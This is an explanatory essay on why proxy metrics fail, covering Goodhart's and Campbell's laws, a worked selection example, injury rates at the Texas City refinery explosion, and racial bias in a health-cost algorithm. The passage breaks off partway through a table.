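# Why proxy metrics fail to capture systemic context in sociotechnical systems

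## What proxy metrics are and why engineers use them

A proxy metric is a measurable quantity that people use in place of a goal they cannot measure directly. For example, a factory tracks its injury rate as a proxy for safety, and a school tracks test scores as a proxy for learning. Engineers, managers and regulators could hardly work without proxy metrics, but these metrics can also mislead them badly, often because the link between metric and goal depends on conditions that nobody recorded.

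A public employment office, for example, exists to help people find work that suits them. Its *goal*, G, is how much better visitors do with the staff's help than they would have done on their own. No record contains that figure, so the agency that funds the office counts something else, such as the number of visitors who start a job each month. This count is the *proxy metric*, or proxy, M. The *discrepancy* is M minus G, with both expressed on the same scale. It is positive when the count overstates how much the office helps, perhaps because many visitors would have found work anyway, and negative when the count understates it.

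The office is also a small *sociotechnical system*, a system whose results depend on how people, organisations and technology interact. Caseworkers, applicants, local employers, the funding agency and the software that matches people to vacancies all affect the monthly count. *Systemic context* means the conditions outside the metric that determine how the proxy relates to the goal: whom the metric covers, how people use the system, how its parts interact and how people respond to being measured. The count doesn't show this context, which here includes whether the town's main employer is hiring or laying off, whether the applicants are recent graduates or have been out of work for five years, and what caseworkers do once they learn that head office ranks them by placements.

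### Why people settle for proxies

*Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes any metric as just a proxy for what people really care about. The UK's National Audit Office (2013), which scrutinises public spending, advises that a perfect performance measure is rarely possible and that choosing a measure means balancing the ideal information against what is available and affordable. In its health example, drugs purchased are an input, people treated are an output, and improved health is the outcome. The outcome is the goal, but it can be the hardest of the three to measure.

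Proxy metrics are sometimes used because a decision has to be made before the outcome can be measured. In *Building less-flawed metrics*, Manheim (2023) gives education as an example. A school may want its pupils to have satisfying lives and become informed citizens, but it has to decide next year's timetable long before anyone can check whether they do. Schools use grade averages and completion rates instead, though Manheim notes that these correlate poorly with the long-term outcomes.

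The event that safety engineers care about may never occur while they are watching. Suppose one chemical plant has a major explosion every fifty years on average and its neighbour has one every twenty-five. The first has an 82 per cent chance of avoiding an explosion in any given decade, and the second has a 67 per cent chance. An inspector who sees no explosion at either plant for ten years therefore learns very little about which is more dangerous. Anyone who wants an answer without waiting decades has to count something more frequent.

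Many organisations have several goals and no agreed way to weigh them against each other. In 1938 Clarence Ridley and Herbert Simon reviewed ways of evaluating city services such as policing, libraries and parks. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *Holding accountability to account*, they concluded that numerical measures were mostly inappropriate, because most services had multiple purposes and weighting them took difficult judgments. They also found that they could never separate a city's effort and competence from the conditions under which its agencies worked, a problem that recurs in the worked example below.

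Some goals leave no direct trace in the data. Thomas and Uminsky describe a 2017 study in which Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer looked for the entries in medical records that best predicted a future stroke. Several of the strongest predictors, including accidental injury, a benign breast lump and colonoscopy, made no medical sense. The records registered strokes as billing codes, and a patient gets a stroke code only if they have access to care, go to a doctor and receive the right tests. The model had largely learned to identify people who use a lot of health care.

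Convenience also shapes proxies. In *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition*, Braganza (2019) points out that the aspects of a goal that are easiest to quantify are the most likely to enter the proxy. The discrepancy between the proxy and the goal therefore tends to consist of whatever is expensive, delayed or awkward to count, and is seldom pure noise. Pressure on the proxy then pushes effort away from those things.

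Proxies can still be reasonable to use. An agency with two hundred employment offices has to divide its budget somehow, and the alternative to an imperfect count may be a manager's hunch, which is also imperfect, in ways nobody can inspect.

### Measures of effectiveness and measures of performance

Systems engineering, the discipline of designing products whose many parts have to work together, distinguishes measures by how directly they reflect the user's purpose. A *measure of effectiveness* assesses whether the product achieves that purpose in its real surroundings. A *measure of performance* describes the product itself, such as its speed or accuracy under stated conditions. *Technical Measurement Guide*, a handbook from the Practical Software and Systems Measurement (PSM) programme, treats the two separately and adds a third kind, technical performance measures. Engineers derive these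 from the measures of performance and track them during design, according to Roedler's (2006) slides on the handbook, also titled *Technical Measurement Guide*. Typical examples are weight, range and availability. The tracked values serve as forecasts, so a drift from the plan gives early notice of trouble.

A health service might buy a rescue helicopter so that more emergency patients survive. One measure of effectiveness might be the share of patients who reach a hospital within an hour. Cruising speed and range are measures of performance, and the projected empty weight is a technical performance measure. An engineer can calculate quite precisely how much an extra fifty kilograms will shorten the range, because that relationship is mostly physics and holds almost anywhere. But the effect of a shorter range on the share of patients who arrive within the hour depends mostly on context, including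 where the hospitals are, how often fog grounds the aircraft, how quickly dispatchers pass on a call and whether a crew is on duty at night.

Engineers still have good reasons to use lower-level measures such as cruising speed. A contract can specify a cruising speed, a test pilot can check it before delivery, and the manufacturer controls it. No manufacturer would accept a penalty for delays caused by slow dispatchers. But a product can meet every measure of performance and still disappoint its users, because whoever chose the measures expected different operating conditions.

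Measures of effectiveness are closer to the goal, but they are proxies too. SEBoK's *Measure of Effectiveness (MoE)* (2025), an entry in an online reference work for systems engineers, defines them as the metrics by which an acquirer, or buyer, will measure satisfaction with the products. The patient a helicopter carries and the family living under its flight path may judge it differently from the buyer.

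### From Ridgway to Goodhart's law

The slogan "what gets measured gets managed" is probably a garbled version of a 1956 article in *Administrative Science Quarterly*, in which V. F. Ridgway warned against the idea. Ridgway called quantitative measures "undoubtedly useful" tools whose side effects may outweigh their benefits, in a passage quoted in Ness Labs' *The fallacy of “what gets measured gets managed”*. Martin's *Dysfunctional consequences of performance measurements* summarises his cases. Interviewers at a public employment agency, whose superiors judged them by the number of interviews they held, hurried through them and placed very few applicants. Investigators with a quota of eight cases a month picked easy ones as the month ran out and left urgent, harder cases waiting. Production managers who tried to set monthly records neglected repairs.

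Ridgway also considered adding more measures as a remedy. With several measures, staff have to guess whether a gain on one outweighs a loss on another. A weighted composite removes the guessing, but one that the US Air Force used set crews against each other and damaged morale. Promising that a figure is only for information does not help much either. Psych Safety's *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements* notes that the most quoted point in Ridgway's article is that people are likely to read even such figures as a definition of what matters in their job.

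Twenty years later, the American psychologist Donald Campbell generalized complaints of this kind into what he called pessimistic laws, now usually known as *Campbell's law*. In Campbell (2011), a reprint of his 1976 paper, he argues that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the process it was supposed to monitor. His police example shows both effects. Some American forces came under pressure over their clearance rate, the share of crimes they solved. Officers could raise the rate by not recording complaints, which made it inaccurate. They could also reward a burglar caught in the act for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, probably including some he had not committed. The burglar then got a lighter sentence the more he confessed, which distorted the justice process itself.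 Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal.

*Goodhart's law* comes from central banking. In the early 1970s, several central banks tried to control inflation through the money supply. Each chose the measure of money that had moved most steadily with national income, but by 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". In *Goodhart's law* (2018), an encyclopedia entry, he describes the sentence as a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation, with no deeper analysis behind it.

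Most people know Goodhart's law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's words: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She wrote this in *‘Improving ratings’*, a 1997 article about the audit of British universities, adapting a phrase of Keith Hoskin's. Her version is catchier than Goodhart's, but also broader and more absolute. Goodhart was describing a relationship between two quantities. The Bank of England could have measured the money supply perfectly and still lost control of inflation, because the link between the two had broken. Strathern's wording puts the fault in the measure, turns a tendency into a certainty, and drops the mention of control.

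Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the regularities in Goodhart's original law are genuine but depend heavily on the institutions in place when the data were collected. On this reading, a target can break a proxy, but so could any change in the surrounding institutions, even one that has nothing to do with the metric. The popular version of the law hides this further implication of the original.

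Manheim distinguishes Campbell's law from Goodhart's law by mechanism, though writers often treat them as the same thing. Campbell observed participants exploiting a metric, while Goodhart observed that an inference about a system failed when the rules changed.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) sort the failures into four variants by cause. They call the person or body that acts on the metric the regulator. The examples of the variants here come from the employment office.

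- Regressional: selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for noise. The office with the best month on record was probably good, and probably lucky as well.
- Extremal: selection pushes the system into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. An office with five times the usual placements may be feeding a single warehouse that replaces its workforce every month.
- Causal: the regulator's own action breaks the link. The agency subsidises one-week contracts, and placements rise without improving anyone's prospects.
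- Adversarial: someone with different goals breaks the link. Caseworkers concentrate on applicants who would have found work anyway, a tactic that Campbell records under the name "creaming".

The variants often occur together, but they have different triggers. Regressional and extremal failures require only selection, as when the agency picks the top entries from a list without changing anything in the system. A causal failure requires the agency to intervene, and it can happen even if the agency understood the system correctly before intervening. An adversarial failure requires other people with their own aims. Incentives can give people such aims, as in the story of the bounty on cobras in colonial India that supposedly led people to breed them.

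Some variants are also easier to predict. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, compares the step from regressional to extremal failure with the step from interpolation to extrapolation. Past data show noise within the familiar range but not a sharp change outside it, so nobody can estimate that change from the data.

### A worked example

The regressional variant has the simplest mathematics. Manheim and Garrabrant model the proxy M as the goal G plus a normally distributed error D, so M = G + D. If G and D are independent, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, their variances add, giving M a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The correlation between M and G is then about 0.71, which most fields would consider very good for a proxy.

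Suppose the agency picks the office with the highest M out of 1,000. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 3.24 on average, and M has a standard deviation of 1.41, so the winner's M averages 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6. G and D have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way, so each accounts on average for half of that score. The winner's expected G is therefore about 2.3. If the agency could rank the offices by G itself, the winner's expected G would be about 3.2.

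The number of offices stands for *optimisation pressure*, meaning how strongly people or algorithms select for high values of the proxy. The same calculation for other numbers gives these averages:

| Offices to choose from | Winner's M | Winner's G | Best G in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

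The winner's G rises throughout the table as selection gets harder, but the proxy overstates it by a growing margin, from 1.1 with ten offices to 3.4 with a million. The steady rise in G depends on the assumptions. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy's distribution, and that with long tails hard selection can become useless or harmful. The table also assumes that the goal and the discrepancy are independent, a simplification that *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops.

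Manheim and Garrabrant say the regressional effect is unavoidable, while *Embedded Agency* calls it the easiest of the four to beat, using Bayes' rule. Both claims hold in this example. An agency that knows the two distributions can halve every M to get an unbiased forecast of G, so it will not expect too much of the winner. But halving every score doesn't change the ranking, so the agency still picks the same office and falls 0.9 short of the best one available.

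So far all the offices have worked under the same conditions. Suppose instead that half of them are in booming regions and half in declining ones. The staff are equally good in both, so G has the same distribution everywhere. In a booming region vacancies lift the placement count whatever the staff do, and the discrepancy averages +1. In a declining region it averages −1. Its spread is 1 in both, as before. The best forecast of G is now half of what remains of M after subtracting the regional average:

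expected G = (M − average discrepancy in that region) / 2

An office with an M of 2 has an expected G of 0.5 if it is in a booming region and 1.5 if it is in a declining one. An agency that ignores the region and simply halves the score wrongly estimates 1 for both. Ranking offices by M can also put them in the wrong order. A booming-region office with an M of 2.5 looks better than a declining-region office with an M of 1.5, but its expected G is 0.75, compared with 1.25 for the other office. The booming-region office has the higher expected G only if its M is more than 2 points higher.

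The effect depends on what the agency is deciding. If it picks one winner out of the 1,000 offices, that office will come from a booming region more than 99 times in 100, but its expected G is still about 2.1, only slightly below the earlier 2.3. But if the agency closes the 100 offices with the lowest counts, about 95 of them will be in declining regions, even though the staff there are exactly as good on average and the unemployed have fewer alternatives.

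*Missing context* means that the relation between M and G varies with the setting, which M does not record. Counting placements more carefully would not help, because the count is already correct. The problem can also arise without anyone gaming the metric or selecting very hard on it. Manheim and Garrabrant's extremal variant includes a case with nearly the same algebra, in which the offset between proxy and goal jumps once M passes a threshold. Here the offset jumps between regions, so an analyst can run into the problem simply by comparing two offices. A recession could cause the same shift within one office, lowering M by 2 on average even though the staff worked as well as before.

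An agency that knows the region and the two averages can subtract the averages and return to the first version of the problem. The example gives those averages, but a real agency sees only M. A higher average count in one region could equally well reflect more vacancies or better staff. To tell these apart, the agency needs evidence from outside the metric, such as vacancy figures or a follow-up of similar people who never visited an office.

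## Injury rates and the Texas City refinery explosion

On 23 March 2005, explosions and fires at BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. Two proxy metrics had misled operators and managers. Control room operators judged how full a tower was from an instrument reading that was wrong by 150 feet. Managers used the rate of personal injuries to measure the refinery's safety, and this rate improved while the equipment that prevents explosions wore out.

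### The reading in the control room

According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's report *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), operators were restarting a 170-foot distillation tower after a month of maintenance. The startup procedure called for roughly six and a half feet of liquid at the bottom. A level transmitter measured the depth, but only between four and nine feet. Operators habitually filled the tower above this range because the level tended to drop during a startup, and losing the flow at the bottom could damage the furnace. The night crew stopped filling when the display read 99 per cent of the range. Investigators later calculated that the tower held 13 feet of liquid at that point.

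The day crew resumed pumping at 9:51 a.m. After muddled instructions about which storage tanks were full, the operator at the control board kept the outlet valve shut. For about three hours liquid went in and practically none came out, yet the displayed level fell:

| Time | Display, % of span | Displayed level | Actual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 93 | 8.65 ft | 67 ft |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88 | 8.4 ft | 98 ft |
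| 12:42 p.m. | 80 | 8.0 ft | 140 ft |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78 | 7.9 ft | 158 ft |

The transmitter worked by weighing a displacer, a solid body that hangs in the liquid. Liquid pushes the displacer up with a force equal to the weight of the liquid it displaces, so a rising level makes it seem lighter. Once the liquid covers the displacer, a further rise no longer changes the upward force, which then depends only on the liquid's density. Hydrocarbons become less dense as they warm.

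In tests after the accident, the submerged transmitter read 100 per cent in a liquid with a specific gravity (density relative to water) of about 0.705. At 300°F, the temperature at the base of the tower when it overflowed, the liquid's specific gravity was about 0.55. That is 78 per cent of 0.705, which matches the reading on the screen and shows that the instrument had been tracking the liquid's temperature all morning instead of its depth.

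Technicians needed a current data sheet to calibrate the transmitter for hot liquid. Nobody had updated the sheet since 1975, when the tower handled a different fluid, and it was in an engineer's office where technicians did not normally see it. A correctly calibrated transmitter could not have measured 158 feet of liquid, but its display would have stayed near 100 per cent, a sign that the level was at or above the top of its range. Instead the reading drifted down, as the operator expected it to while the tower warmed.

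Other instruments could have exposed the error. A separate alarm, set at 7.9 feet, failed to sound. The sight glass, a window onto the liquid, had been too dirty to read for years. The transmitter's own alarm had been on since 3:09 a.m., but operators expected it to activate during any startup. The flow meters showed 20,000 barrels a day entering the tower and 4,100 leaving. The 4,100 figure was false, but even the difference between the displayed figures was enough to fill about 30 feet of the tower every hour. The control system displayed the two figures on separate screens and did not calculate the difference.

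At about 1:14 p.m., liquid spilled over the top of the tower into a pipe leading down to the relief valves. The valves opened and sent it to a drum whose stack vented straight to the air. Liquid shot out of the stack, evaporated and formed a flammable cloud, which an idling diesel truck probably ignited. All 15 people killed were contractors in or near office trailers, some only 121 feet from the drum. None of the contractors needed to be there for the startup.

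The reading was a fair proxy for the liquid level only while the surface was within the transmitter's five-foot range and the liquid had the density assumed in the calibration. The screen did not show whether either condition held. The level had also risen above the transmitter's range in 15 of the 19 startups over the previous five years, but the tower had not overflowed like this.

### Injury rates in the company's offices

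BP's main safety figure was the recordable injury rate, roughly the number of injuries needing more than first aid per 100 full-time workers a year. The refinery's 2003–2004 bonus plan gave half its weight to cost measures and a tenth to safety, which it measured only by the injury rate. Managers' performance contracts also included deaths, days away from work and vehicle accidents, but no measure of the condition of the process equipment.

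The refinery did have better figures than injury rates. Its process safety group, which was responsible for preventing fires, explosions and chemical releases, tracked equipment inspections, relief valve tests and the completion of safety actions. By 2005 none of these affected anyone's bonus. BP had removed the completion rate for safety actions from the bonus formula in 2003. The rate fell from 95 per cent in 2002 to 79 per cent in 2004, and the group's manager linked the fall to that change.

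Meanwhile, the plant was deteriorating. Amoco, which owned the refinery until it merged with BP in 1999, cut maintenance spending heavily during the 1990s, and BP then sought a further 25 per cent cut in fixed costs. In 2002, reviewers commissioned by the site's director rated personal safety as excellent but reported serious concern about a major accident, citing more than 80 hydrocarbon releases in two years. BP's auditors in 2003 again found personal safety strong and the condition of the plant poor. Either document was enough to show that the injury figures did not reflect the state of the equipment.

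In late 2004 the refinery hired the Telos Group, a consultancy, to survey 1,080 employees and interview 112. The consultants found an exceptional fear of catastrophe, and workers who thought managers were "too worried about seat belts". They suggested that managers focused on injuries because these counted for or against them while they were in the job, whereas the damage from saving money on equipment might not appear until someone else was in charge. The refinery's business plan of 15 March 2005 included a warning that the site would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". Two days later, less than a week before the explosion, the refinery's top manager told supervisors that the year's safety performance so far might be the best ever.

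BP had already encountered this problem at its Grangemouth refinery in Scotland, which had a large fire and two serious process upsets in 2000. In 2004, three of the company's senior engineers, including the process safety manager at Texas City, published the lessons from those incidents. They wrote that measures such as days away from work are not good indicators of process safety, and they urged companies to develop separate indicators for major hazards. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that several BP managers, including executives, knew little about the incidents or their lessons.

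BP's managers therefore had plenty of warnings, and a better metric might not have produced the money for repairs. But the injury rate did influence at least one important decision. After three deaths at the refinery in 2004, BP's executives considered intervening further. According to the company's vice-president for safety in refining, they held back because injury rates had improved. OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator, also used injury rates, concentrating its inspections on sites where they were high. This left less attention for refineries where a rare disaster was the main danger.

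### Why falls and explosions have different causes

Most workplace injuries are simple mechanical ones, such as falls. A fall usually involves one person and a nearby hazard, and a handrail, better boots or more careful habits can prevent it. A refinery explosion requires a large amount of flammable material to escape and ignite. Engineers guard against that with layers of equipment: instruments, alarms, relief valves, and flares that burn off escaping gas.

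A layer of protection can fail without hurting anyone, because the others still work. A broken alarm does not raise the injury rate, and neither does a vapour cloud that drifts away without igniting. Flammable material had escaped from the same stack in eight serious incidents before 2005, and the refinery's owners investigated only two of them as safety incidents.

A campaign against injuries can succeed completely without making an explosion less likely. In 2004 workers at Texas City reported 48,000 observations under a programme to encourage safe behaviour. The programme may well have prevented some falls, but the observations rarely covered process equipment or management.

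The two kinds of accident share some causes, since a company that skimps on training and staffing exposes workers to both. Many safety professionals went further and assumed that minor injuries and deaths occur in fixed ratios and have the same underlying causes, an idea associated with the American safety writer Herbert Heinrich. Under that assumption, reducing cuts and sprains would also reduce deaths.

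### What an injury rate can show

The standard American measure is the *total recordable incident rate*:

rate = recordable injuries × 200,000 / hours worked

A hundred full-time employees work about 200,000 hours in a year, so a rate of 1.0 means one recordable injury per hundred workers. An injury or illness is recordable if it involves loss of consciousness, medical treatment beyond first aid, or time away from normal duties. The rate doesn't measure severity. BP's version counted a death the same as any other injury, and OSHA's excludes deaths.

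*The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) tested how well a company's past injury rates predict its later ones. The study was done for the Construction Safety Research Alliance, a partnership of companies and academics. Ten construction companies supplied monthly counts of recordable injuries, deaths and hours worked, and the researchers fitted a statistical model to each company's record. They attributed 96 to 98 per cent of the variation in the rate to chance. Past rates predicted later ones reasonably well only with at least 100 months of data, and the researchers found no discernible association between the injury rate and deaths.

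The size of the dataset is uncertain. Hallowell and colleagues report 17 years of data in their summary but 15 in their description of the method. They put the total at 3.26 trillion worker-hours, which over 15 years would take about 109 million full-time workers, far more than ten construction companies could employ. A total of 3.26 billion, or about 109,000 workers, would be believable.

This uncertainty affects the result on deaths. American construction has about ten deaths per 100,000 workers a year. At that rate, 109,000 workers would suffer roughly 160 deaths in 15 years, spread over 1,800 monthly company records. With so few deaths, the study could easily miss a moderate association between injury rates and deaths, and it does not report how large an association it can rule out. The finding is a good reason not to treat a falling injury rate as proof that the risk of death is falling,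 but it is weaker evidence that the two are unrelated.

The imprecision of the rate is easier to establish. Suppose a company has one recordable injury in 200,000 hours. If injuries occur independently and at a constant average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. The researchers use an approximation called the Wilson interval, which for a count of k gives 95 per cent confidence limits of about

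k + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(k + 0.96)

With k = 1, the interval is 2.92 ± 2.74, or 0.18 to 5.66. The company's underlying rate could plausibly be less than a fifth of the observed 1.0 or more than five times as high. If it has two injuries in the next 200,000 hours, the interval becomes 0.55 to 7.29, so managers can learn almost nothing from the apparent doubling. A company whose true rate stayed at 1.0 would have a 37 per cent chance of having no injuries in any such period.

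Reporting a rate as 1.0 implies confidence that the true rate lies between 0.95 and 1.05. For a large number of injuries, k, the margin of error is about 1.96 × √k, which equals 5 per cent of k when k is about 1,540. At one injury per 200,000 hours worked, it would take about 300 million hours to record that many injuries. The Texas City refinery, with about 1,800 employees of its own, would have needed around 85 years. Similar arithmetic determines how far driverless cars must travel before anyone can show that they are safe.

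The calculation assumes that every hour carries the same risk and that injuries are independent, but neither is strictly true. Restarting a tower is more dangerous than running it steadily, and one explosion can injure 180 people. Differences in risk between hours matter little by themselves, because the yearly total still follows an almost Poisson distribution around the average. Clustering matters more. If injuries always came in pairs, a company would need twice as many hours for the same precision, or about 600 million. Changes in the underlying risk from year to year also widen the range of likely results. Extra care after an accident could narrow it, but realistic departures from the assumptions probably make the rate less precise overall than the study suggests.

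The researchers modelled each company separately, so their finding that the rate is 96 to 98 per cent random applies to changes in a company's rate over time, not to differences between companies. Two companies with steady true rates of 1 and 3 would both show almost purely random movement from month to month, even though workers at the second would be injured three times as often.

Differences that large can show up within a year. If one company of 500 workers has 5 recordable injuries in a year and another of the same size has 15, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven only about 4 per cent of the time. The rate can therefore identify a company with a serious injury problem, even though it cannot rank companies with similar records.

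The injury rate also has practical strengths. In *Measuring & Monitoring Safety Performance With High-Energy Control Assessments*, Oguz Erkal and Hallowell (2023) describe it as objective, easy to understand and based on one standard definition, although companies sometimes underreport. Alternatives that measure prevention differ so much between companies that they can't be compared. Ordinary injuries are also worth preventing for their own sake, and an honestly reported count is a direct measure of success at that.

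Oguz Erkal and Hallowell propose tracking the risk of death by counting safeguards. An observer lists every hazard on a site with at least 1,500 joules of energy, about that of a 76-kilogram person falling two metres. The score is the share of these hazards with a control that still works when someone makes a mistake. In their example, a crew lifting a structure over a pipe faced nine such hazards and had adequate controls for five, a score of 56 per cent. Observers can collect this information without waiting for an injury.

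### Process safety indicators after Texas City

The refining industry adopted a related approach that uses two kinds of indicators. *Leading indicators* measure whether safeguards are working, for example whether inspectors have examined equipment on time. *Lagging indicators* count past harm or failures, such as leaks. In *Summary of CSB Evaluation of ANSI/API Recommended Practice 754*, Gomez (2012) lists the lack of effective process safety indicators, at BP and across the industry, among the main findings on Texas City.

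The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an engineering body, published a set of definitions in December 2007. They became the basis of the American Petroleum Institute's *Recommended Practice 754*, a standard first released in 2010 and now in its third edition, from August 2021. It arranges the indicators in four tiers, from lagging to leading:

| Tier | What companies count | Who defines it | Intended use |
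|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leaks and other releases of greater consequence | The standard | Public reporting |
| 2 | Releases of lesser consequence | The standard | Public reporting |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems, such as running beyond safe limits | Each company | Internal |
| 4 | How well staff carry out safety work | Each company | Internal |

Keim, testifying for the institute, gave examples of Tier 4: completed safety actions, training on schedule, checks on safety-critical equipment and emergency drills.

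Figures from Texas City suggest how useful a count of leaks can be. The refinery's recorded losses of containment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004, yet in July 2004 it reported its best injury rate ever. The Wilson intervals for the two counts, 362 to 440 and 561 to 657, make chance an unlikely explanation for the rise, though fuller reporting could account for some of it.

Serious releases are much rarer, so their counts are imprecise. A refinery with one Tier 1 event in a year has the same interval as the company with one injury, 0.18 to 5.66 events. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board objected that the standard did not address the statistical validity and power of its indicators. The American Petroleum Institute lists statistical validity as a guiding principle, but requires it only at one or more of the industry, company and facility levels. An indicator can therefore satisfy the principle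 across the industry and still be of little use for judging a particular refinery.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board also objected that the thresholds exclude many small releases that might be early signs of larger ones, and that companies define Tiers 3 and 4 differently, which prevents comparison between sites. Unions objected to the process as well, and three withdrew from the drafting committee in August 2009, according to Keim.

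In October 2022, after the third edition, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2022) closed its recommendation to the institute as an "Acceptable Alternative Action". The agency thereby accepted the industry's response, but its decision does not show that refineries with good scores have fewer explosions. To test that, researchers would have to follow many sites for years and compare their Tier 3 and Tier 4 results with later Tier 1 events. The lack of common definitions makes such a study harder.

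Leading indicators can also go wrong in the ways Ridgway described in 1956. Staff at Texas City often ticked off safety steps that nobody had carried out, and maintenance workers could close a job order without finishing the job. The day before the explosion, a supervisor told technicians who were testing the alarms that there was no time for more checks, then initialled the procedure as though they had finished. The restart would have scored well on a count of completed startup checks.

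Equipment tests are harder to fake. An earlier safety review had dismissed overfilling the tower as not credible because the tower had a level transmitter and an alarm. Engineers who derive indicators from design assumptions, a method described in a later section, would have had a reason to check that both devices worked before anyone filled the tower.

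## Health care cost as a measure of health need

A proxy can be reliable for one group of people and unreliable for another, so that decisions based on it favour one group. This happened with a commercial algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra help with chronic illness. The algorithm scored patients by predicting the cost of their care, and Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

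In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) could trace how the error arose because they had the algorithm's inputs and predictions as well as the patients' later health and costs. Outside researchers rarely have all of this data for a commercial product.

### How the algorithm chose patients

Many American health systems run *care management programmes* for people with complicated illnesses. Dedicated nurses help these patients keep their conditions under control, and clinics reserve extra appointments for them. The programmes are expensive, so health systems want to enrol the patients who will benefit most.

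Benefit is hard to predict because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the programme. Health systems therefore used health need as a proxy for benefit, assuming that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most. Insurance data do not record future health needs, so developers used predicted future spending as a proxy for need.

The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including each patient's age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs. The developer left out race. The *label*, the recorded outcome that developers train an algorithm to predict, was the patient's total medical spending in the following year.

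The hospital in the study ranked its patients by this score and automatically identified those above the 97th percentile for the programme. If a patient was above the 55th percentile, the hospital sent background information to the patient's primary care doctor, who considered whether the programme would help.

### Equal scores, unequal illness

The researchers compared the scores with the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. They measured health mainly by the number of active chronic conditions, such as diabetes or heart failure. At the 97th percentile of the scores, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and White patients had 3.8.

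At equal scores, Black patients also had worse vital signs and laboratory results. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a marker of blood sugar over the past few months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. From earlier medical studies, the researchers calculated that gaps of this size correspond to differences in death rates of 7.6 and 30 per cent respectively.

Yet the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients' care went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients' care $4,995. In the top 5 per cent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

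Both findings can be true because hospitals and insurers spent less on equally ill Black patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year on average. The gap was $1,144 when the researchers compared patients with the same specific illnesses. Hospitals and insurers spent less on specialists and planned hospital surgery for Black patients, and more on emergency visits and dialysis.

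Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of coverage cannot explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty accounts for part of it, because patients may lack transport to the clinic or be unable to take time off work. Distrust and discrimination may also contribute. In a trial in Oakland, California, Black patients accepted more of the recommended preventive care when researchers randomly assigned them a Black doctor.

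A simplified example shows why a more accurate forecast would not have helped. Suppose each chronic condition adds $4,000 a year to a patient's costs, but a Black patient costs $1,801 less than a White patient with the same conditions. A White patient with three conditions costs $12,000. A Black patient with three conditions costs $10,199, and would need about 3.45 conditions to reach $12,000. A perfect forecast of cost gives the patient with 3 conditions and the patient with 3.45 the same score. In general:

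difference in illness at equal scores = shortfall in spending / cost of one more condition

The $4,000 figure is invented, and real spending does not rise linearly with illness. The actual difference at the 97th percentile was one whole condition. But the formula has no term for forecasting error, so eliminating that error would not remove the difference.

As with the employment offices in booming and declining regions, the average gap between proxy and goal differed between the two groups, and the score did not reflect this difference.

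### Why ordinary checks missed the problem

A hospital could have run sensible checks on this algorithm and found nothing wrong. It could have confirmed that race was not an input and that predicted costs closely matched actual costs in each racial group, which is a test of *calibration*. But that test compares the proxy only with itself, so the hospital could not have learned from any number of cost records that a dollar of spending corresponded to more illness in one group than in the other.

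Counting how many patients the algorithm selected from each group would have been misleading. Black patients had 1.9 chronic conditions on average, compared with 1.2 for White patients, so their greater need justified a larger share of the places than they got. But an auditor might have concluded that the algorithm favoured them, because they made up 11.9 per cent of the sample but 17.7 per cent of those above the 97th percentile, and their average score was slightly higher than that of White patients.

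Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024), in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, distinguish biased labels from other fairness concerns, such as unequal selection rates. They argue that equalising those rates can hurt the people it is meant to protect. In their lung cancer example, screening the same share of every racial group means scanning low-risk Asian and Hispanic people while missing some Black people who would benefit. Equal selection rates at the hospital would have cut the Black share of places from 17.7 to 11.9 per cent.

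*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that a conventional validity test would have approved cost as a measure of health need. That is true if the test checks only whether cost is well recorded and predictable. Comparing cost with an independent measure of illness, separately for each group, would have exposed the problem, and Obermeyer and colleagues did essentially this.

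### Changing the label

*Label choice bias* is the error that comes from training an algorithm on an available label instead of the outcome people want. Nobody can observe the ideal outcome here, so the researchers compared several imperfect labels. They trained three new models on two-thirds of their data, changing only the label, and tested them on the remaining third.

One model predicted total cost. Another predicted avoidable cost, which the researchers defined as spending on emergency visits and hospital stays. The last predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. For each model, the table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of predicted risk:

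| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
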